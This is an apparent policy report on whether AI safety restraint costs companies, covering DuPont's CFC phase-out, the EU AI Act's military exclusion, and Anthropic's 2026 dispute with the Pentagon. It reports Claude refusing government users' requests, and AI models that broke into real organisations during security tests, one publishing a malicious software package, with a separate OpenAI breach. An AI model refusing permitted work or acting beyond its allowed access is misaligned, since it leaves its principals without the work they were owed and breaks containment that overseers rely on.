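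Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, analysed more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for countries and regions than for firms or industries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, suggests this could happen because firms that cannot cope with a new rule may close and more productive ones may take over their business. A country could therefore gain from strict AI rules even if its leading AI company did not. These studies mostly concern pollution rules that applied to a whole industry, so they are weaker evidence about a firm that restrains itself when its competitors do not.

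### DuPont and the 1978 aerosol ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont said the theory was unproven, but promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

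Some customers acted before the government. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, while European governments rejected the American approach and let their producers continue. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American manufacturers lost about 20 per cent of the global market as a result. They also ended up with too much factory capacity, so they could not raise prices in real terms for more than a decade.

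Falkner writes that DuPont spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s. The company withdrew the funding in the early 1980s, when new reports lowered the predicted ozone loss to 2 to 4 per cent and the Reagan administration showed little interest in more regulation. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal.

### The treaty and the substitutes

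British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began modelling the effect of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont supported a worldwide limit on emissions, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It thought substitutes could be on sale in quantity in about five years if the incentives were right. European producers suspected DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough.

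In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production and consumption of CFCs by 1998 and to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In March 1988 an expert panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within about a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Weeks earlier, it had told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all," the environmental lawyer David Doniger said in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the treaty's 50 per cent cut into a complete ban.

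DuPont expected to do well from the change. The new chemicals were likely to sell for five to ten times the price of the old ones, although they also cost more to make. In 1989 the company said it would begin commercial production of one of them, HFC-134a, by the end of 1990, several months before its British rival ICI.

The market was less profitable for DuPont than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning with water-based solutions, or stopped needing to clean at all, which hurt the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress imposed a windfall tax on CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont and the other big producers still gained substantially, and that small producers, especially in developing countries, were the main losers. Their paper gives prices and forecasts but no profit figures for the substitutes, so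 the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Profit or science

DuPont says it followed the science. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC business, says the company's position evolved with the best available scientific information. Another DuPont official told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect in the week of the 1988 decision. The timing partly supports them, since the company changed position in 1986 after its own modelling and again in 1988 after the panel reported.

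Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise money and regulation instead. CFCs were barely profitable by the mid-1980s, and DuPont was better placed than most of its rivals to develop complicated substitutes. Its managers also expected strict American rules if they did nothing, and after 1978 they had good reason to fear rules that applied only in the United States. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by the campaign group Greenpeace, the company was still telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

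The suspicion of a secret breakthrough is probably wrong. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) compared patents on 14 possible substitutes with patents on similar chemicals unrelated to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent relative to the others, or about 135 per cent by another method. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped suddenly in 1987 or 1988, but they rose gradually. The increase was also about as large for chemicals that consumers never encountered, so consumer pressure was probably not the main cause.

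The two explanations are compatible. The science made some kind of regulation likely, and DuPont's commercial interests explain why it wanted a treaty instead of an American law. DuPont led mainly by being the first big producer to support a rule for everyone, not by giving up CFCs before its rivals. It was still making them in the mid-1990s.

### What made a gain possible

DuPont could gain because it had a head start on substitutes. Chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades, but companies still had to test them for toxicity, build factories and adapt equipment, so the common claim that the substitutes were ready before the treaty is too strong. DuPont had its earlier research and enough money to finish the work. Its customers could also afford the higher prices, because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

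The Montreal Protocol also bound DuPont's competitors, unlike the 1978 ban, after which DuPont lost business to Europe. It restricted trade with non-members, which made it harder for producers to escape the rules by moving abroad. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban the sale of AI chips to non-members for a similar purpose.

An AI company that wanted to repeat DuPont's success would need something to sell once the rules took effect. If the rules were safety standards, a company with good testing tools or secure data centres might be able to sell them to others, or at least comply more cheaply than its competitors. A pause on training is less promising, because the company would have no substitute for a new frontier model and would have to keep selling its old ones.

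The rules would also have to bind its rivals. A pause in the United States alone would leave out Chinese companies, as the 1978 ban left out European producers. A military exemption that included contractors could create the same problem inside one country, because an AI company in DuPont's position might do better by competing for a Pentagon contract than by supporting the pause.

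## The European Union's AI Act, its military exclusion and its influence abroad

The European Union tried to lead on AI safety by writing the first broad AI law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, claims that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". The Act expressly exempts military and national security work. It has been in force long enough to give some idea of what the EU gained by going first.

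The Act regulates AI mainly as a product. It bans some practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Companies that sell general-purpose models have to document them, and if a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, they must also assess and reduce its most serious risks. The Act does not limit training, and under Article 2 it does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market.

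### What "exclusively" means

Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states, regardless of whom they hire to do the work. It also excludes AI systems from the Act to the extent that they are sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. The exclusion also covers systems outside the EU market whose output is used in the EU only for these purposes, such as an American targeting program that sends its results to a European headquarters.

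The exclusion therefore depends on the purpose, so the Act can apply to the same software for one customer but not another. The Act's recitals are explanatory passages that help courts interpret it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, a company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes has to comply with the Act, but an army can still use that system for military purposes without following it.

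The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply this to systems that recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. A company that offers such a system for both police work and national security has to comply with the Act, but a private firm that runs one for an intelligence agency to gather intelligence does not. The Act always covers police work, even when the police are preventing threats to public security, and the work of the EU's own police and border agencies.

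The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exclusion means. The Court has defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state, which includes preventing terrorist attacks that could destabilise a country, but police forces also work to prevent terrorist attacks. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that the Court distinguishes national from public security by how serious and specific the threat is. A developer can hardly know how serious or specific a threat will be when it sells the software.

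### How national security entered the text

The Commission's 2021 draft excluded only AI for "military purposes". Slovenia proposed excluding AI for national security too while it was chairing the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate laws. The final Act followed the Council's position, according to *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a French legal commentary.

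Governments relied mainly on the EU's founding treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For armed forces, recital 24 adds that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. The French commentary finds this argument convincing for autonomous weapons, because rules for them need to be worldwide rather than regional.

Civil society groups objected while the law was still in draft. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that seven other groups endorsed, argues that nobody can say in advance that a technology is only for national security. Its example is Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, nominally for national security. Governments allegedly also used it for police work, and human rights violations followed. The groups wanted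 each security exemption to pass a test of necessity and proportionality.

They also replied to the treaty argument by citing the Court's 2020 ruling that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. ECNL adds that the Act sets basic standards for accuracy and security in software and does not tell governments what security policy to follow. Vogiatzoglou reads the 2020 ruling as limiting the exception to what governments do themselves, without private companies. If she is right, the Court could narrow Article 2(3)'s exclusion for contractors.

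The governments have a good case for excluding armed forces, which the EU has little power to regulate, but a weaker one for excluding an intelligence service that uses commercial software on its own population. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) accepts that the EU is unlikely to add military AI to the Act now, but warns that leaving it unregulated could greatly increase geopolitical risks. It suggests a separate European agreement on military AI that would reuse the Act's risk categories.

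### Three examples

Suppose the French army buys a licence for a commercial model. The company has to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models because it also sells the model to the public. The Act does not cover the army's use, even if the army fine-tunes the model on classified data. The army benefits from the documentation and any safety tests the civilian rules required, but no AI Act regulator can check what it does with the model.

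If a company trains a model only for the army, the Act probably doesn't apply, because Article 2(3) begins by protecting national security powers from the whole Act. The military exclusion plainly covers the finished system, but it mentions "AI systems", while the duties on training data and serious risks apply to "general-purpose AI models". A strict reader could therefore argue that the company has put a model on the market by selling it to the ministry, and so has to assess its risks. This argument wouldn't apply if the ministry trained the model itself, because there would be no sale.

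In the third example, a contractor builds a face recognition system to guard army bases and later sells it to a city's police. The Act now covers the system because it is being sold for law enforcement, and the police must make sure it complies before they use it. They cannot use it to search crowds in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a specific terrorist attack. For other uses it would probably be high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. A system already in service by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly, although the 2024 text required public authorities to comply by August 2030. The police could therefore use a former military system for several years before the high-risk rules applied to it.

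A pause could copy the rule on changes of use, but it would have to be stricter. The police can bring a face recognition system into compliance by testing and documenting it. Nobody can undo the training of a model above the pause's limit, so the pause would have to forbid civilian use of that model altogether.

Vogiatzoglou expects companies that sell to both police and security agencies to need two versions of a product, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. That seems too strong, because an army can buy the compliant version. A company needs a second version only if the army wants something the Act forbids or makes expensive. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that systems built solely for national security, to avoid the Act, would be profitable. If so, that should limit how many systems are built outside the Act. A pause would be different, because there would be no compliant version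 of a new frontier model for an army to buy.

### Whether the exclusion spread

| Text | Defence | National security | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Excluded if the purpose is exclusively military or defence | Excluded if the purpose is exclusively national security | Bans, checks on high-risk systems, and fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Council of Europe convention | Excluded | Governments may leave it out but must respect human rights law | Governments must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is in use |
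| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Excluded if the AI is solely for defence | Excluded if the AI is solely for national security | Risk reviews and labels, and fines of up to 30 million won (about €21,000) |

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force. The convention also excludes defence, but this need not reflect the EU's influence, because the organisation's founding statute put national defence outside its remit in 1949. The exception for national security is newer, and Vogiatzoglou finds it hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exception. Governments that violate human rights when using AI for national security would still be liable under that older convention.

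South Korea passed its AI law in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, writes in *Burying the Brussels Effect* that South Korea borrowed the EU's language of risk and transparency but left out its bans and its heavy inspections before launch. The South Korean law therefore imposes far lighter duties, but it excludes defence and national security much as the EU's does, with a presidential decree to specify which AI qualifies.

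Binding duties are uncommon elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that only 22 per cent of the provisions it surveyed, including the EU's, are in binding law. South Korea's law resembles the AI Act more in its military exclusion than in its duties, but that is weak evidence of European influence, because governments have their own reasons to want such an exemption. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, had largely exempted American security agencies before the AI Act was final.

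### How the Brussels effect is supposed to work

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad because firms or governments outside the EU adopt them. The law professor Anu Bradford, who popularised the term, thinks it depends on five conditions, which Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, reviews:

- The EU's market is large enough that companies do not want to leave it.
- EU officials have the expertise and power to enforce the rules.
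- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Companies cannot easily escape by moving their business to another market (Bradford calls this inelasticity).
- Making separate versions for the EU and for everyone else costs too much (non-divisibility).

To illustrate the last condition, suppose that maintaining a separate version for the rest of the world costs a company €5 million a year, while selling the EU version everywhere would cost it 1 per cent of its sales outside the EU. With €300 million of such sales, it would lose €3 million, so selling one version is cheaper. With €1 billion, it would lose €10 million, so it would make two versions. The break-even point is €500 million. Companies with most of their customers outside Europe are therefore the least likely to spread EU rules, unless separate versions are very expensive.

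Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this reasoning to the draft Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They tentatively predicted that companies would sell some EU-compliant AI abroad and that other governments would copy parts of the law. They thought companies were particularly likely to sell compliant products abroad in medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology, because developers would have to build in the requirements early. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional. They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the law, and expected neither country to have as much influence as the EU.

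These conditions do little to restrain armies. The Brussels effect works because companies want to sell to European customers, and a foreign army that trains a model for its own use is not selling it in Europe.

### Which firms and governments followed

Most of the leading American developers have accepted some of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply with those rules. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

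Researchers disagree about whether the code changes what companies do elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes both positions. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full paperwork. Iradukunda (2025) replies that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so they reach customers in every country. Iradukunda is probably right about the safety measures, but less so about the paperwork. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their own safety frameworks in 2023, so it is hard to know how much of their behaviour is due to the code, and the companies may also have influenced Brussels.

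Company documents show less sign of influence. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' privacy policies still use terms from the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, but that the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Mistral, a French company, was the only one to refer to the Act explicitly. This is weak evidence, since privacy policies are mostly about data, which is not the main subject of the Act.

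Some foreign companies have to follow the Act because it covers AI systems whose output people use in the EU. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) describes African banks and financial technology firms that have to work out how the Act may affect them. A Kenyan bank that complies for its European customers is obeying a law that applies to it directly. Its compliance would be evidence for the Brussels effect only if it also applied the EU's rules to its Kenyan customers.

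Few governments have copied the Act closely. CEPA lists Peru, which has two AI laws along EU lines, and Norway, which is taking the Act into its own law but has close legal ties to the EU. Canada's bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in late 2024, though industry had already weakened some of its provisions. Britain, Japan and Singapore prefer lighter rules, and Switzerland chose the Council of Europe's convention instead. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey of twenty requires model developers to evaluate their models.

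Crum suggests another model, experimentalist governance, in which countries try different rules and copy whatever seems to work. South Korea's mixture of European vocabulary and light duties fits this model better than the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) argues that the Act could even reduce the global reach of EU policy. According to Crum, the paper's concern is that the Act uses the methods of product safety law to protect fundamental rights, so other countries might copy its rules without gaining that protection.

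### The delay and American pressure

The EU postponed much of the Act before it applied. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the Act's effect on companies to be strongest for high-risk products, so their main prediction remains largely untested.

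The official reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up authorities. Politics probably mattered too. Crum notes that the American government sided with its technology companies after Trump's re-election, and that European companies and politicians also asked for relief. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (October 2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argued that competition over AI seemed to have reversed the Brussels effect.

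The EU has not fully reversed course. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The Omnibus also added a ban, which takes effect in December 2026, on AI that makes sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. But enforcement has started slowly. A year after the first bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

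The EU may also lack the enforcement capacity that Bradford's theory requires. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* reports that most of the bodies meant to check high-risk systems have not yet been chosen, and expects regulators to fall back on testing methods from the countries where the systems were built, mainly the United States. The EU would then be applying American standards under European law. A longer delay could let the EU build its own capacity, though Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Omnibus is mostly cosmetic and only gives Brussels more time.

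### What Europe gained

The Act has given the EU some influence over how other governments write about AI. The legal concept of "general-purpose AI" and much of the language of risk levels come from it. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* describes a common belief among European officials that passing the first such law would also bring a lasting economic advantage. Bradford thought the EU might gain commercially if customers preferred AI that met high standards.

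There is little sign of this so far. The most advanced European developer, Mistral, falls below the computing-power threshold that the twenty-jurisdiction survey uses to define the frontier. American companies were already ahead when the Act passed, so the Act did not cause this gap, but it has not closed the gap either. Many of the Act's rules do not apply yet, so it is too early to judge whether strict rules will push European companies to innovate, as Porter's hypothesis predicts.

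The Act also gives European developers no obvious head start. American companies must meet the same rules to sell in Europe, so they can offer customers the same assurance. DuPont gained from the ozone treaty because it was ahead on substitutes, and no European AI company seems to have a similar lead. Small firms may find the paperwork harder than Google does. CEPA warns that investment and talent could move to places with lighter rules, although the delay has reduced that risk for now.

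The Act affects military strength only indirectly. TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports that Mistral has developed defence models with the German company Helsing since early 2025. The exclusion lets them do this without the Act's checks, but it does not give them more chips or better engineers. The article also points out that a European company that wanted to refuse a military use, as Anthropic did in the United States, could rely only on its contract, because the Act gives it no regulator to appeal to.

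The exclusion would limit the EU's role in negotiating a pause. The EU can set rules for companies that sell AI in its market, but it could not bind the French or German army to a pause by amending the Act, because the treaty leaves national security to member states. A pause that covered Europe's armed forces would need each government's agreement.

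## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

The EU exempted armed forces from its AI rules. Anthropic tried to limit what militaries could do with its models, and in early 2026 it refused to sell to the Pentagon without those limits. OpenAI took on classified work. It slowed down later that year because its models had broken into another company's systems. Comparing the two firms is the best recent test of whether restraint costs an AI developer money, but the results are hard to interpret because both were also releasing new models and changing their prices.

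### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In talks the following winter, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance within the United States and to fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Limiting Claude to lawful uses would not have ruled out either one, because US agencies can legally buy some kinds of personal data without a warrant, and Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon field autonomous weapons after senior officials review them.

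The talks collapsed at the end of February. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that the company was trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and formally applied the label on 3 March. It bars Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and from other contractors' Pentagon work.

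### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's reply

The Pentagon mainly worried that Claude might refuse an order. Anthropic trains its models to decline some tasks. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) In one case, Claude would not answer questions from researchers at an agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way.

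Officers need to know that the tools they plan around will work, and the Pentagon argued that people could die if a model stopped following instructions in the middle of an operation. The war with Iran began within days of the dispute, so this was a real possibility. There is also a democratic argument, which Trump made crudely. Voters can replace a president who misuses the army, but not the executives of an AI company that decides which lawful missions to support.

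According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" Those restrictions are far broader than the two uses Anthropic says it refused, so the two sides disagree about what the terms were.

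Anthropic and its supporters reply that the government exaggerated the danger. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Anthropic had fixed the refusals the court cited, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government users, after deployment. Seventeen former national security officials, who served presidents of both parties, told the court that the decision "came first, with rationales supplied after the fact", since Hegseth announced it four days before he signed the formal finding. The military also kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks failed.

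The Pentagon has a strong case for buying from someone else, because it does not have to accept the conditions that Anthropic is free to set. The case for the label is weaker, because the Pentagon could have let the contract end instead. Its best argument for the label is that other contractors might build Claude into systems the Pentagon depends on, where a refusal would do just as much damage. But the law that Hegseth used requires him to find that no less drastic measure is reasonably available, and a rule about which systems could contain Claude might have been enough.

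### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth based the label on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on one of them. She found that officials had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company and had violated its right to free speech. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the other statute, two to one.

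The appeals judges did not think Anthropic was hostile either, but they disagreed about whether that mattered. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act defines the risk as the possibility that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier could "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute required malice. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions on AI.

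On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks this one probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision seems to have appeared by early December, so the label stands for now.

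The ruling adds to the obstacles that NSPM-11 creates for a voluntary pause. Under the majority's reading, a company that could cut off the Pentagon's copy of a dangerous model might be a supply-chain risk even if its only motive was safety. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to stop service over unpaid bills would also be one. A cautious company would probably leave its military customers out of any such pause, which would give the Pentagon an unwritten exemption.

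### Who did the work instead

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. Altman said the agreement reflected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon could use the models for all lawful purposes. Google followed in April, and the Pentagon announced more agreements in May. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), and would no longer rely on one provider.

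Up to a third of the work was therefore still running on Anthropic's models three months after Hegseth signed the finding. The NSA reportedly kept using an Anthropic model too. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to deal with. In November he said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or for its supply chain, which does not rule out other uses.

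Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the armed forces of frontier AI for long. If Altman's description of OpenAI's agreement is accurate, the refusal may have had some influence on the terms other companies asked for. But limits in an agreement that also permits every lawful use may not restrict much in practice.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The direct cost to Anthropic was small. Government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. Even if Anthropic had earned the whole $200 million contract in a single year, the money would have been about 2 per cent of its annual revenue rate at the end of 2025.

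The indirect cost is harder to measure. A defence contractor that uses Claude in its Pentagon work may have to find, report and remove every use, and might decide it is simpler to buy another model for the whole company. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. It also warned that customers may delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings do not show that many customers have left.

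Anthropic grew very quickly, whatever it lost. Its annual revenue rate, roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in May 2026, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These sources are weak on their own, but Anthropic's later filings support them. Its revenue was about $11.5 billion from April to June, equivalent to $46 billion a year, and $16.96 billion from July to September, equivalent to $68 billion a year.

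| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | About $11.5 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating result, April to June | Profit of $974 million | Loss of $10.1 billion |
| Operating result, July to September | Loss of $567 million | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Valuation in November | About $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

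Anthropic's figures come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which took the financial results from the company's amended prospectus. The April to June revenue is calculated from the growth rate given there. The valuation counts all the shares Anthropic could have to issue, at the price in its November share sale. OpenAI's results come from documents it showed to investors, described in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Its April to June revenue is also calculated, from growth of roughly 50 per cent. Anthropic's numbers are more reliable because investors can sue a company over a false prospectus.

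The firms also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay when they buy Claude through a cloud partner such as Amazon, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some of these sales, according to the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The difference may be large. In September, reports put OpenAI's annual rate at about $70 billion, but the company's own figure was closer to $50 billion, and partners' sales reportedly explained the gap. If the same ratio held throughout the quarter, OpenAI's revenue on Anthropic's basis would be:

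$10 billion × 70 ÷ 50 = $14 billion

That would put it $3 billion behind Anthropic instead of $7 billion, and it would still be losing far more money.

Anthropic's revenue rose 144 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, which was the first full quarter after Hegseth's decision. The dispute clearly did not cripple the company, but the growth does not show that the dispute helped, since sales might have grown even faster without it.

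### Why customers chose Claude

There is some evidence that people rewarded Anthropic for its stand. Claude's phone app topped Apple's American download chart on the weekend after Trump's order. But the app is free to download, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

For businesses, the product seems to have mattered more. The Wall Street Journal partly attributed Anthropic's lead in sales to its popular coding tool, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slower growth in the third quarter to users disliking several of Anthropic's models and to OpenAI's impressive new one. He adds that some people blame the season.

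Customers' behaviour in the summer of 2026 is the best test available. Anyone choosing a supplier for its safety record had good reason to avoid OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach in July. Yet OpenAI's quarterly revenue grew by nearly half, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed to better models, lower prices and AI agents. OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on it and Anthropic rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a post based on Wall Street Journal reporting. By early December the share had fallen back to the mid-30s, after customers responded coolly to GPT-6.2.

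These shares come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between many companies' models by changing a line of code. Its users probably react to a new model much faster than a bank with a yearly contract. The comparison is also harder to interpret because Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July, so a worried customer may have seen little difference between the two companies. Still, the shares moved with model launches, and nothing in the figures looks like a response to a safety event.

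A safety reputation could still matter in ways these figures don't measure. It might get a company onto a bank's list of approved suppliers, from which the bank then picks the best model. Some safety work also improves the product directly, since businesses want software that follows instructions and does not delete their files. So far, though, Anthropic's growth mostly shows that a careful company can sell a lot if its models are good, and does not show that customers paid for the caution.

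### What counts against Anthropic's claim to lead

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in the same week that it refused the Pentagon. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, took effect on 24 February. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

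The company can defend this with the usual argument against stopping alone, that less careful rivals would take the lead. That is reasonable, but it means the promise lapses in a close race, which is when developers take the most risks in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Refusing the Pentagon also put less than 1 per cent of revenue directly at risk, while a long pause would threaten nearly all of it.

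Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than its annual revenue rate in the third quarter. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford to delay a model by some weeks. A pause of a year or two would be much harder, because it would have to pay for chips it could not use for training. As a public benefit corporation, it has to weigh its stated purpose against its shareholders' interests, so the law allows it to put safety ahead of profit to some extent. Its founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters.

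In October thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The six-week delay in November went somewhat further, since no other company had to match it.

Anthropic's testing was not especially careful either. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model broke into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The models were supposed to attack practice targets, so these were containment failures much like OpenAI's, though smaller.

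Anthropic disclosed what had happened, and at the end of August it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI took similar steps that month, so it is hard to call either company the leader on containment.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

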